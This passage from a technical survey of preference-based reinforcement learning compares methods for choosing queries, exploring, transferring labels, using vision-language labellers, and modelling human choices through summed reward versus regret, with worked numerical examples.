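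Cropping creates more variety, but it can contradict the person's answer. Suppose a robot arm reaches for a drawer for 45 timesteps with no reward, then pulls it open in the last five for a reward of 1 each, a total of 5. In the other clip, the arm hovers near the handle for all 50 timesteps at 0.08 each, a total of 4, so the first clip wins. If both clips are cropped to the same 40 consecutive timesteps, the hovering clip always totals 3.2. The drawer-opening clip beats that only if the crop keeps at least four of its last five timesteps. Nine of the eleven possible crops don't, so the copied label is wrong for them. When the reward is steady, as in walking at constant speed, cropping doesn't cause this problem.

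Researchers have kept using SURF's cropping after dropping the rest of the method. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) used it when they re-ran QPA, a 2024 method, with 20 shortened versions of each labelled pair. Each version kept 35 to 45 of the 50 timesteps, so cropping removed at most 30% of what the teacher had judged. They did not test SURF itself.

### Exploring where the reward models disagree

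RUNE, also from 2022, changes what the agent does between queries. PEBBLE explores for its own sake only before the first query. RUNE keeps adding an exploration bonus afterwards, so the agent's reward for a timestep is

average of the reward models + β × their standard deviation.

If three reward models give a timestep 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.245. Adding β times the standard deviation to the average gives 0.512 when β is 0.05, the starting value in Ni and colleagues' tests. That is just enough to make the timestep more attractive than one that gets 0.51 from all three models. The weight β then shrinks exponentially, halving about every 6,900 timesteps at a decay rate of 0.0001 per timestep.

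RUNE's bonus assumes that reward models disagree wherever the labels don't determine the reward. Driss and colleagues tested this assumption by training three agents, each with its own reward model learned from the same labels. If the models had represented different goals, the agents should have behaved differently. But their paths overlapped heavily, and the system performed much like a single agent with a single reward model. The bonus therefore shares a weakness of disagreement sampling, which misses gaps in the labels when all the models predict the same rewards there.

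Behaviour that the reward model is uncertain about may also be irrelevant to the task. Ni and colleagues mapped where a robot arm went while learning to turn a door lock, and found that with RUNE its movements were not particularly concentrated around the lock. RUNE still averaged a 60% success rate over six tasks in their tests, against 53% for PEBBLE, but newer exploration methods have since outperformed it on the same kind of task.

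### Informative queries or relevant ones

Disagreement and entropy sampling select pairs whose answers the reward model can't predict. Hu and colleagues, who proposed QPA, objected that such pairs may show behaviour the agent has abandoned. Suppose a robot has learned to walk, but its replay buffer still contains many clips of crawling. The reward models may disagree strongly about which of two crawls is better. An answer would settle the disagreement but wouldn't help the robot walk better.

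QPA therefore picks pairs at random from the agent's latest behaviour. It also draws half of each training batch from recent experience, so the critic learns most about the situations the new labels describe. The 2017 method also drew its candidate pairs from recent behaviour, because its on-policy agents kept no old experience. The problem QPA addresses grew with PEBBLE's replay buffer.

The opposite danger is that an agent shows people only its current behaviour and so never learns that they would have preferred something else. In a small maze, Driss and colleagues gave QPA and their own method, PB², the same first four labels. Both learned to favour the upper left of the maze, a dead end for the task, and QPA was still there after 20 labels.

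Results on two navigation tasks suggest that the choice between recent clips and older, more varied ones should depend on how much the agent has already learned. On an open 10 by 10 field, where the reward is minus the distance to a goal, QPA, which favors recent clips, did worse than PEBBLE with four labels (−406 against −324), six and eight, but better with ten (−112 against −165). In the maze, QPA did worse with 8 and 12 labels and better with 16 and 20. With few labels, old and varied clips may show the teacher options that the current policy ignores. Once the reward model is roughly right, recent clips help to refine it. But these are averages of five runs that varied widely, and the methods differ in more than their queries.

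Ni and colleagues' robot-arm tasks don't settle the dispute either because, as in 2017, a rule that helps on one task can hurt on another. QPA averaged 53% success, the same as PEBBLE with entropy sampling. QPA succeeded more often at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but less often at closing a window (26% against 60%).

### Clips that are easier to tell apart

SENIOR and PB² both aim for pairs that a person can judge with confidence. In the earlier DAPPER test, people couldn't distinguish most pairs of very similar clips, which supports this aim.

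SENIOR first estimates how much the robot's hand moves in each clip from how densely its positions cluster, and keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main line of movement in each clip, and selects pairs in which these lines differ most, meaning the cosine of the angle between them is lowest. But principal component analysis doesn't show which way the hand moved along the line, so two identical movements can score −1, as if they were opposites, unless the program fixes the sign in some other way.

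The method also has an exploration bonus that divides how often a position appears in the labelled preference data by how often the agent has been there recently. This draws the arm towards places that people seem to like but that it has rarely visited. In the door-lock test, the arm was concentrating on the area around the lock by 200,000 timesteps.

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks, with 250 labels on four of them and 1,000 on the other two. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate after a million timesteps from 53% to 86%. They also added it to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), a 2022 method that adjusts the reward model partly according to how well the critic's values fit the labels. This raised MRN's average from 54% to 97%. Each of SENIOR's two parts helped on its own, but using both worked best.

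However, an oracle answered every query, and all pairs are equally easy for an oracle. SENIOR's gains must therefore come from more useful clips and better exploration, not from fewer labeling mistakes. In a separate test with 10% wrong labels, results with SENIOR's selection rule fell on both tasks that Ni and colleagues tried. The errors were random, so clear movement in the clips could not have prevented them.

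PB² gets distinct clips by rewarding two of its three agents for reaching states that distinguish them from the others. A separate network predicts which agent produced each state. In the walking tasks, the agent's reward for a state includes 0.25 times the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct agent. This term lowers the reward by 0.27 if the network assigns equal probability to all three agents, but by only 0.03 if it assigns 90% to the correct one.

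In the maze, this let one of the three agents find the way out of the dead end after 12 labels. Comparisons between its clips and those of the other two then corrected the shared reward model, and by 16 labels all three agents followed the better route. With eight labels, PB² was last, with an average return of 19. With 20, it reached 146, against 111 for QPA and 98 for PEBBLE. The teacher made the task easier, because its answers came from a reward that Driss and colleagues wrote to increase along the correct corridors. A person who knew the maze could give such answers, but a reward based on straight-line distance to the exit would not.

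Three or four agents worked best on Walker. When the agents shared ten queries per session, a fifth brought no significant benefit. After each session, the two exploring agents restart from a copy of the third agent's networks, which keeps them from drifting into behaviour that is distinctive but useless.

### Planning towards uncertainty

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined uncertainty about the reward with uncertainty about the world. Its agent also learns to predict the outcome of each action. At every timestep it samples 512 possible sequences of 7 or 11 actions, predicts their outcomes, refines the best candidates over six rounds and carries out only the first action. A sequence scores higher the larger its predicted rewards and the more the agent's models disagree about the rewards, the next states or the value of the final state. Once the labels run out, the agent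 stops planning and uses an ordinary learned policy.

They tested this on ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 labels from the true reward. UBP2's success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 76.1%, compared with 61.6% for MRN and 60.8% for RUNE. This average depends on how fast an agent learns as well as how well it finally performs. An agent that jumps from 0 to 100% success a fifth of the way through training averages 80%, while one that does so after three fifths averages 40%.

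Removing parts of the method shows where the gain came from. An agent that planned the same way but ignored all uncertainty averaged 62.6%, hardly better than RUNE, so learning to predict the environment was not enough. Removing only the bonus for uncertain rewards, which is the idea behind RUNE, barely lowered the average (to 75.5%), while removing the bonus for uncertain predictions of the next state lowered it more (to 69.8%). On these tasks, uncertainty about the environment seems to be a better guide to exploration than uncertainty about the teacher's preferences.

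The choice of queries mattered about as much. Without UBP2's rule, the average fell to 69.3%. The rule adds the mean and the standard deviation of the models' predictions that the first clip wins. Three predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 score 0.83, but three predictions of 0.99 score 0.99. If the program lists the expected winner first, it would therefore choose a pair on which all the models agree over one on which they are sharply divided, so this is not uncertainty sampling in the usual sense. The expected winner often has a high predicted reward, so the answer may check behaviour that the agent is about to pursue. QPA uses recent clips for a similar purpose.

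UBP2 did not do best on every task. RUNE was better at pressing a button on a coffee machine, and methods that don't predict the environment did better on the running cheetah when the agents learned from images instead of joint positions. Hammering a nail remained hard for every method. With up to 10,000 labels, which would take a person 8 to 14 hours to provide, UBP2 averaged 30% and RUNE 5%.

### Knowledge from other tasks

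If people like smooth, direct movements in one task, they probably like them in the next. Hejna and Sadigh used this idea in 2022 to pretrain a reward model on other tasks, but their method needed thousands of labels for each of about ten tasks, and hundreds or thousands more for the new one. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 100 human labels for each of two or three related tasks in most experiments, and none for the new one.

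Their system first converts each clip into a short list of numbers and subtracts one clip's list from the other's. Training makes these differences similar across tasks while keeping the information about which clip people preferred. On the new task, a matching algorithm called *optimal transport* pairs unlabelled comparisons with the labelled comparisons they most resemble, and a weighted vote among the matched labels determines each new label. If 60% of the weight comes from comparisons in which the first clip won, 30% from those in which the second won and 10% from ties, the new label is "first clip", with a confidence of 0.6. The system lowers this confidence if the new comparison is unlike anything in the old tasks. SURF, by contrast, either kept or discarded each machine-made label.

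A comparison from a task of sweeping an object into a hole matched one from a window-closing task because, in each pair of clips, one arm approached its target more efficiently. Such matches can teach an arm how to move, but not whether to put a block on the left or the right if no earlier task contained that choice. Wang and colleagues limit their claims to related tasks.

PrefO2O matched or beat PEBBLE, which got its labels from the true reward, on several simulated tasks. PrefO2O's policies, transferred to a real robot arm, stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw trajectories. PEBBLE was the stronger comparison method and used no human labels, although the abstract describes PrefO2O as matching methods that use real human feedback. Hejna and Sadigh's method did receive human labels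 on the new task, but only 100, far fewer than it was designed for.

Another comparison is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that label accuracy fell sharply for RL-VLM-F, a method in which an AI model labels images of the new task, when the earlier tasks used a different robot. RL-VLM-F uses nothing from the earlier tasks, so changing them should not have affected its accuracy.

Pretraining doesn't need labels if it only teaches the system how an environment behaves. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first pretrained a system this way on recorded behaviour without rewards. They then needed labels only to choose a direction in the space of learned features, typically a few hundred numbers, not to train a new network from scratch. This resembles the weighted sum of features in APRIL, except that the features come from pretraining.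 Because general-purpose features may not separate good behaviour from bad on a particular task, Yang and colleagues also used the labels to adjust the features.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it can compare pictures of a robot if someone describes the goal. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to label single frames instead of clips from three Meta-World tasks. In some experiments, they had it rank three, four or five frames at once.

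To learn from a ranking, they used the *Plackett-Luce model*, which treats it as a series of choices of the best remaining item. If three frames have predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first is chosen first with probability 0.665. The second is then chosen over the third with probability 0.731, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With two frames, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The alternative is to split a ranking into pairs, ten for five frames, and train on each pair separately.

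The Plackett-Luce model gave no reliable advantage over splitting the same rankings into pairs. It did best on the button-pressing task with five frames per ranking, where it reached 26% success against 7% for pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Ranking more frames at once didn't consistently help either.

Success depended much more on the task. The best setting for each task opened a drawer in 92% of attempts, closed a door in 54% and pressed a button in 45%. The paper's oracle baseline scored 86%, 100% and 88%. The success rates alone don't show whether wrong rankings or the use of still frames caused the shortfall on the door and button tasks. Still frames suit tasks in which progress is visible, such as opening a drawer, but would be a poor way to judge a gait.

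A model answered these queries, but Katkuri and colleagues still had a good deal of work to do. They wrote a description of each goal, tried various camera positions and made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view. They also had to find tasks the model could judge, since it did poorly on grasping. The model costs money to use, and a free alternative with 8 billion parameters produced no successful policies in a preliminary test on a reaching task.

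The human time saved in return was modest. Each run in the main experiments used 728 queries, and a person working at the pace of the 2017 contractors could answer that many pairwise queries in 36 to 61 minutes. With a quarter as many queries, each a ranking of three frames, success at opening the drawer fell from 74% to 49%, and one run in five failed completely. An automatic labeller is more valuable when the same description and camera can be used for many runs.

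PrefO2O similarly depends on hidden work. People labelled the earlier tasks, and someone first had to train policies of varying quality to produce the clips they judged. In both cases, the researchers also used the simulator's own measure of success to check whether the agent had learned the right behaviour from the labels. On a task without such a measure, a person would have to watch the result.

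### How far the results can be compared

The table lists the budgets and teachers in these experiments. In each paper, the researchers ran the competing methods themselves, so the results for RUNE and QPA come from researchers who were proposing other methods.

| Experiments | Tasks | Labels per run | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues: SENIOR, PEBBLE, MRN, RUNE, QPA | six robot-arm tasks | 250 or 1,000 | oracle |
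| Driss and colleagues: PB², PEBBLE, RUNE, QPA | two navigation tasks | 4 to 20 | program using the true reward |
| Driss and colleagues: PB², PEBBLE, RUNE, QPA, RIME | four walking and running tasks | 100, 250 or 1,000 | oracle, or a program that guesses on similar clips |
| Nabail and colleagues: UBP2, MRN, RUNE | ten robot-arm tasks | 500 to 10,000 | oracle |
| Wang and colleagues: PrefO2O | seven robot-arm tasks, one walking task | 100 per earlier task, none on the new one | people on the earlier tasks |
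| Katkuri and colleagues: rankings and pairs | three robot-arm tasks | 728 in the main tests | GPT-5.6 Luna |

SENIOR and UBP2 share four tasks, but comparing their scores directly would be misleading. UBP2 had two to four times as many labels on these tasks, and its scores are averages over training, while SENIOR's are final success rates. Their clips also differed in length, lasting 50 timesteps in SENIOR and 10 in UBP2. As a result, UBP2 used twice as many queries on the window-closing task but showed the teacher only 10,000 timesteps of behaviour, compared with SENIOR's 25,000. Which labelling budget is smaller depends on whether a person spends more time watching clips or choosing between them.

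Tuning may also favour the new methods. Ni and colleagues kept the published settings for the competing methods, but tried several decay rates for SENIOR's own bonus and reported the best results. Nabail and colleagues chose the planning distance separately for each task, an option that RUNE and MRN don't have. Neither practice is unusual, but each could explain part of a gap. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain gaps as large as SENIOR's 33-point lead over PEBBLE, but the seven-point difference between RUNE and PEBBLE, with five runs per task, could easily be chance.

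The choice of teacher matters most for claims about human effort. SENIOR and PB² are meant to make clips easier for people to compare, but no people judged the clips in these experiments. PB²'s teacher guesses whenever two clips have similar returns, which at least penalizes queries that people would find hard. But two clips can look very different and earn the same return, or look nearly identical and earn different returns because of one touch of a door handle. A direct test would time people on pairs chosen by each method and check how often they change their answer when they see a pair again.

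## 2022 to 2026: does summed reward explain how people choose?

Most of the newer methods kept the 2017 assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward except when they make a mistake. Experiments with an oracle can't test this, because the oracle is a program written to choose clips by their summed true reward. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, and found that this fitted people's answers better.

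### Regret

In one example, Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward in the second clip, and the first clip ends before any penalty, so the first clip has the higher summed reward even though its car is about to crash. They suspected that most readers would choose the second clip.

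Regret also takes into account where a clip starts and ends. Let V be the value of a state, meaning the most reward that an agent could expect to collect from there onwards. If every action has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)).

A clip's regret is the amount of reward the agent can no longer get because of its choices during the clip. It is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is the logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first's. This differs from the 2017 formula only in the quantity being compared.

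Suppose a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step on a plain road and 2 for each step on brick. In one clip, the van follows its best route for three steps over brick and stops next to the destination. In the other, it starts closer to the destination but drives three steps away from it on a plain road.

| Clip | Summed reward | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
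| Towards the destination, on brick | −6 | 44 | 50 | 0 |
| Away from the destination, on plain road | −3 | 48 | 45 | 6 |

The summed-reward model predicts a 4.7% chance that a person will prefer the first clip, while the regret model predicts 99.8%. The models differ most when the reward is the same at every step until the end, as in chess or football, or when the aim is to reach a goal quickly.

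When chance affects the outcome, the full version of regret measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck. In the earlier example, a risky action either wins a prize or loses 10. If the prize is 11, the risk is worth taking, so the risky clip has zero regret even if the agent loses, and the safe clip has a regret of 0.5. If the prize is 9, the safe clip has zero regret and the risky one has 0.5. Error-free answers based on regret therefore show which action is better, which an oracle's answers could not. Knox and colleagues proved a general version of this: with unlimited answers about every possible pair, the top-ranked clips contain exactly the best actions.

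The proof applies to ideal answers, which people may not give. A viewer who sees the agent lose 10 may prefer the safe clip even if the gamble was sensible. The regret model also assumes people can recognize the best behaviour, which is less likely if they don't know the task well.

### How a summed reward can imitate regret

Two rewards can lead to the same best behaviour and still give clips different sums. Choose any number Φ for each state, with zero for states where the episode ends, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

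r′ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. Over a clip, each Φ in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so without discounting only the ends remain:

new sum = old sum + Φ(end) − Φ(start).

Over a whole episode, Φ(end) is zero, so the return changes by −Φ(start). The agent can't influence where it starts, so the best policy stays the same. But the ranking of clips can change, because clips start and end in different states.

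If Φ is the value V, the new sum equals minus the regret. In the delivery example, the sums change from −6 and −3 to 0 and −6, so the clip that ends next to the destination now has the higher sum. A reward model trained with the 2017 formula can therefore fit regret-based answers, but it learns a different reward, one that already counts progress towards the destination.

In reinforcement learning, that shaped reward is called the *optimal advantage*. It measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, so the best action gets zero and worse actions get negative numbers. In 2023, Knox and colleagues studied what happens when people answer according to regret but researchers treat the learned numbers as ordinary rewards. In principle, the agent still learns the right behaviour, because its highest possible total is zero and it reaches that total by always taking the best action.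 But if the learned numbers are all too low or too high by the same amount, the agent can learn to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

If that problem is avoided, the mistake does little harm, which helps explain why the summed-reward model has worked so well even though it describes people poorly. Knox and colleagues still considered adding up future rewards unnecessary, because an agent that knows the advantage of each action can simply take the action with the highest one.

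### What 50 people preferred

The 2022 study used a van on a 10-by-10 grid, with the rewards from the example above. Some squares also had coins worth 1 or roadblocks worth −1, and hitting a sheep ended the episode with a loss of 50. Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They explained the rewards as amounts of money, set the van's financial outcome as the goal and let the participants drive the van themselves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

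The researchers removed participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers, counting ties but not "can't tell" responses. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could calculate each clip's summed reward and regret and check which predicted the answers better.

| Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
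| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model had a loss of 0.57, which was 0.12 lower than guessing, while the summed reward model's loss was 0.07 lower than guessing. But a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 57%, so much of what people chose remained unexplained. Ties account for part of this, because the loss on a tie can't go below 0.69.

A second test used only pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is the most direct evidence against the summed-reward model, because the reward inside the clips could not explain this preference.

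The researchers also used the answers to learn rewards. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. With between 18 and 91 labels, regret succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the labels specifically to help summed reward, and without those labels it did worse than driving at random. They also made regret harder to judge by designing the map so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route.

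Still, the experiment used one small map where every action had a predictable result. It didn't test whether people ignore luck, or whether regret would predict their choices between clips of Atari games and simulated robots.

### The case for summed reward

The summed-reward model is much simpler to use than the regret model. To calculate regret, a program needs the value of each state under the reward it is still learning, so every change to the reward creates a new reinforcement learning problem. Knox and colleagues avoided solving each one from scratch by preparing a set of policies in advance and estimating values from them. Even with a reward of only six features, their method was slower and its training loss was unstable. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* acknowledges that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler and much research builds on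 it.

Summed reward also has a good record, including on the simulated robots in 2017. But those tasks may not show how the summed-reward and regret models differ. When a simulated cheetah runs steadily, its prospects for future reward are about the same at the end of a clip as at the start, so the two models rank clips in nearly the same order.

Instructions also affect how people choose. The 2017 labellers were told to judge only visible events, which encourages adding those events up. Knox's participants had no such rule and were thinking about the van's final earnings. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and the labelling screen. If so, researchers could teach labellers to answer the way the reward model assumes, as the title of *Influencing Humans* suggests.

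The instruction doesn't seem to have worked completely, though. The Enduro labellers preferred cars that were closing in on others, which fits regret better than summed reward, because summed game score gives no credit for overtaking that happens after the clip ends.

### Letting some moments count more

Other researchers kept the idea of adding up rewards but changed what goes into the sum. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, made two changes. The reward for a timestep can depend on everything that happened earlier in the clip, and each timestep has a learned weight. The formula from 2017 then compares weighted sums,

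S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H.

A transformer, a neural network that processes a whole sequence at once, produces both the rewards and the weights. Suppose a robot moves smoothly for two timesteps and then hits a wall, with rewards of 0, 0 and −1. Weights of one third each give a weighted sum of −0.33. If people react mainly to the collision, the network can learn weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which give −0.8.

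A reward that depends on the past could help with the "reward pits" of the 2018 Atari experiments. But ordinary reinforcement learning assumes the current observation is enough to predict the reward. If the reward depends on history the agent doesn't observe, the agent can receive different rewards in two situations that look identical to it.

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) kept the summed reward but changed how the reward model divides it among timesteps. The system learns to predict what happens next and measures how much each timestep matters for those predictions. An extra loss pulls each timestep's reward towards its share of the clip's predicted total, based on that importance. If the predicted total is 4 and three timesteps have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their target rewards are 2.8, 0.8 and 0.4.

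Many ways of dividing a clip's total reward among its steps fit the same labels. One way to choose among them is to give more reward to the steps that matter most for predicting what happens next, but this is only a guess about what the labeller cares about. A door swinging open may matter both to the predictions and to the labeller, but a dropped tool can change what happens next even if nobody cares about it.

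Even if people add up rewards, a limited number of labels may not be enough to recover the individual rewards. Yang and colleagues compared the true rewards with those fitted using the Bradley-Terry model on two Walker tasks, running and flipping. The fitted rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and policies chosen with them earned much less than those chosen with the true reward.

### From comparisons straight to a policy

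Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to use regret without calculating values. It relies on the bonus for unpredictable behaviour that SAC uses. With such a bonus, the best policy π satisfies

advantage of an action = α × log π(action),

where α sets the size of the bonus. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the regret formula. The chance that a person prefers the first clip becomes the logistic function of

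α × (sum of log π over clip 1 − sum of log π over clip 2).

Suppose each clip has ten timesteps, α is 1, and the policy gives every action in the first clip a probability of 0.5 and every action in the second 0.4. The difference between the clips' summed log probabilities is 10 × log(0.5/0.4) = 2.23, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 90%. If the person does prefer it, training makes its actions more likely and the other clip's actions less likely. The method needs no reward model, and the policy learns by ordinary supervised training, but there is no separate reward for scoring new experience.

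PAWS, the 2026 method from Taranovic and colleagues, keeps a network that gives each timestep an advantage but uses only the sum over a clip. The labels constrain only these sums, so Taranovic and colleagues argue that the individual numbers are unreliable. The policy learns by imitating recorded clips, and each clip counts in proportion to

exp(A / λ),

where A is its summed advantage. If three clips have sums of 2, 1 and 0 and λ is 1, they get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. With λ at 0.5, the best clip gets 87%. PAWS sets λ so that a chosen share of the data effectively counts, 10% for robot arms and 30% for walking robots.

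The researchers tested PAWS on ten Meta-World tasks, using clips that four policies of different quality had recorded in advance. They also collected human labels for two of the tasks. Ten people, none of them authors, each compared 50 pairs per task, without a tie button. The table shows average success rates:

| Method | Ten tasks, 50 simulated labels | Ten tasks, 500 simulated labels | Pressing a button, 50 human labels | Opening a door, 50 human labels |
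|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46% | 57% | 45% | 74% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 43% | 68% | 48% | 56% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% | 55% | 77% |
| PAWS, simple network | 51% | 78% | 56% | 86% |
| PAWS, transformer | 52% | 78% | 57% | 82% |

With human labels, PAWS clearly led only on the door task. Its advantage over Preference Transformer on the button task was one or two percentage points, well within the margin of error. The results on four walking and running tasks were similar. One of the two versions of PAWS always came first, but which one varied with the task and label budget.

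The human results don't settle whether people use regret or summed reward, because the methods differ in much more than their model of how people choose. PAWS even trains its network with the same formula as the 2017 method. Treating the network's outputs as advantages instead of rewards changes only how the agent uses them afterwards.

The simulated labels did not favour summed reward this time either. The teacher was the best of the four policies, and it preferred the clip whose actions it would have been more likely to take. Contrastive Preference Learning assumes this rule, yet it did worse than Preference Transformer, which assumes weighted rewards. Having the right model of the teacher seems to have mattered less than how the algorithm used a small number of labels.

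The benefit of working with whole clips is easier to isolate. When the researchers kept the same network but weighted each action by its own advantage, average success with 500 labels fell from 78% to 67% with the simple network and to 63% with the transformer. In another test, they trained the transformer on 64-timestep clips but updated the policy with shorter pieces, and success fell from 78% at 64 timesteps to 64% at eight.

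The drawback is that PAWS gives every action in a clip the same weight. If a robot reaches for a handle well but then misses it, the policy learns to imitate the reach and the miss equally. This problem was mostly absent from the test data, because each clip came from a single policy and was likely to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expected that weighting each action separately would work better if good and bad actions alternated at random.

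### Judging where the agent is heading

SP3O, the 2026 method discussed earlier for its analysis of clip length, has neither a reward model nor a value network. Assmus and colleagues objected that regret requires people to know the best possible behaviour, which they may not. They assumed that people add up the reward in a clip and then guess how well this particular agent will do afterwards. If the van stops next to its destination but usually drives past it, the clip gets less credit than it would under regret.

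Unlike regret, their formula doesn't subtract the value of the starting position, so a van that starts close to its destination can score well even if it drives badly. The effect of the starting position averages out over many random pairs, but it adds noise to each comparison.

SP3O collects several votes on each pair of clips and converts the vote share into an estimated difference in score. If 40 of 50 votes favour the first clip, the estimated difference is log(40/10) = 1.39. The algorithm then makes the first clip's actions more likely, in proportion to that difference, and limits the size of the update much as PPO does.

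The researchers compared SP3O with three other methods without reward models, all of which judge whole trajectories. They tested the methods on a simulated ant, cheetah and swimmer, with 100 runs per setting. Comparisons for one method used fewer viewed timesteps, and the rest used equal numbers. With the longest episodes, at least one of SP3O's three clip lengths beat all the other methods on every robot. On the swimmer, SP3O improved as episodes got longer while the others got worse.

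These results support comparing short clips rather than whole trajectories, but they don't support SP3O's account of how people choose. A program generated all the answers using SP3O's own formula, and it took the agent's later rewards from the recording instead of estimating them. The experiments also did not include any method that uses a reward model, such as PEBBLE.

SP3O needs far more answers than people could provide. With episodes of 1,000 timesteps and clips of 20, each update uses 2,250 pairs and 50 answers per pair. Over 100 updates, that is 11.25 million answers, or more than 9,000 hours of work at three seconds each. A reward model trained on old answers can score new behaviour, whereas SP3O needs new answers for each update. Assmus and colleagues acknowledged that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggested using rules or AI models as judges.

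The researchers tested SP3O on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. In common language-model training, people compare complete responses and each response gets a single score, so the whole response is in effect one long clip. SP3O instead compared individual sentences, which were judged by a program that detects toxic language. For a given amount of change to the original model, SP3O reduced toxicity more than Online DPO and about as much as P3O, two methods that compare whole responses. When the researchers let the model write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 64, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the other two slowed down. Longer responses contain more sentences to compare, and a judge can usually tell whether a sentence is toxic without reading the rest. A sentence in a proof or a story is harder to judge alone, because its quality often depends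 on the sentences around it.
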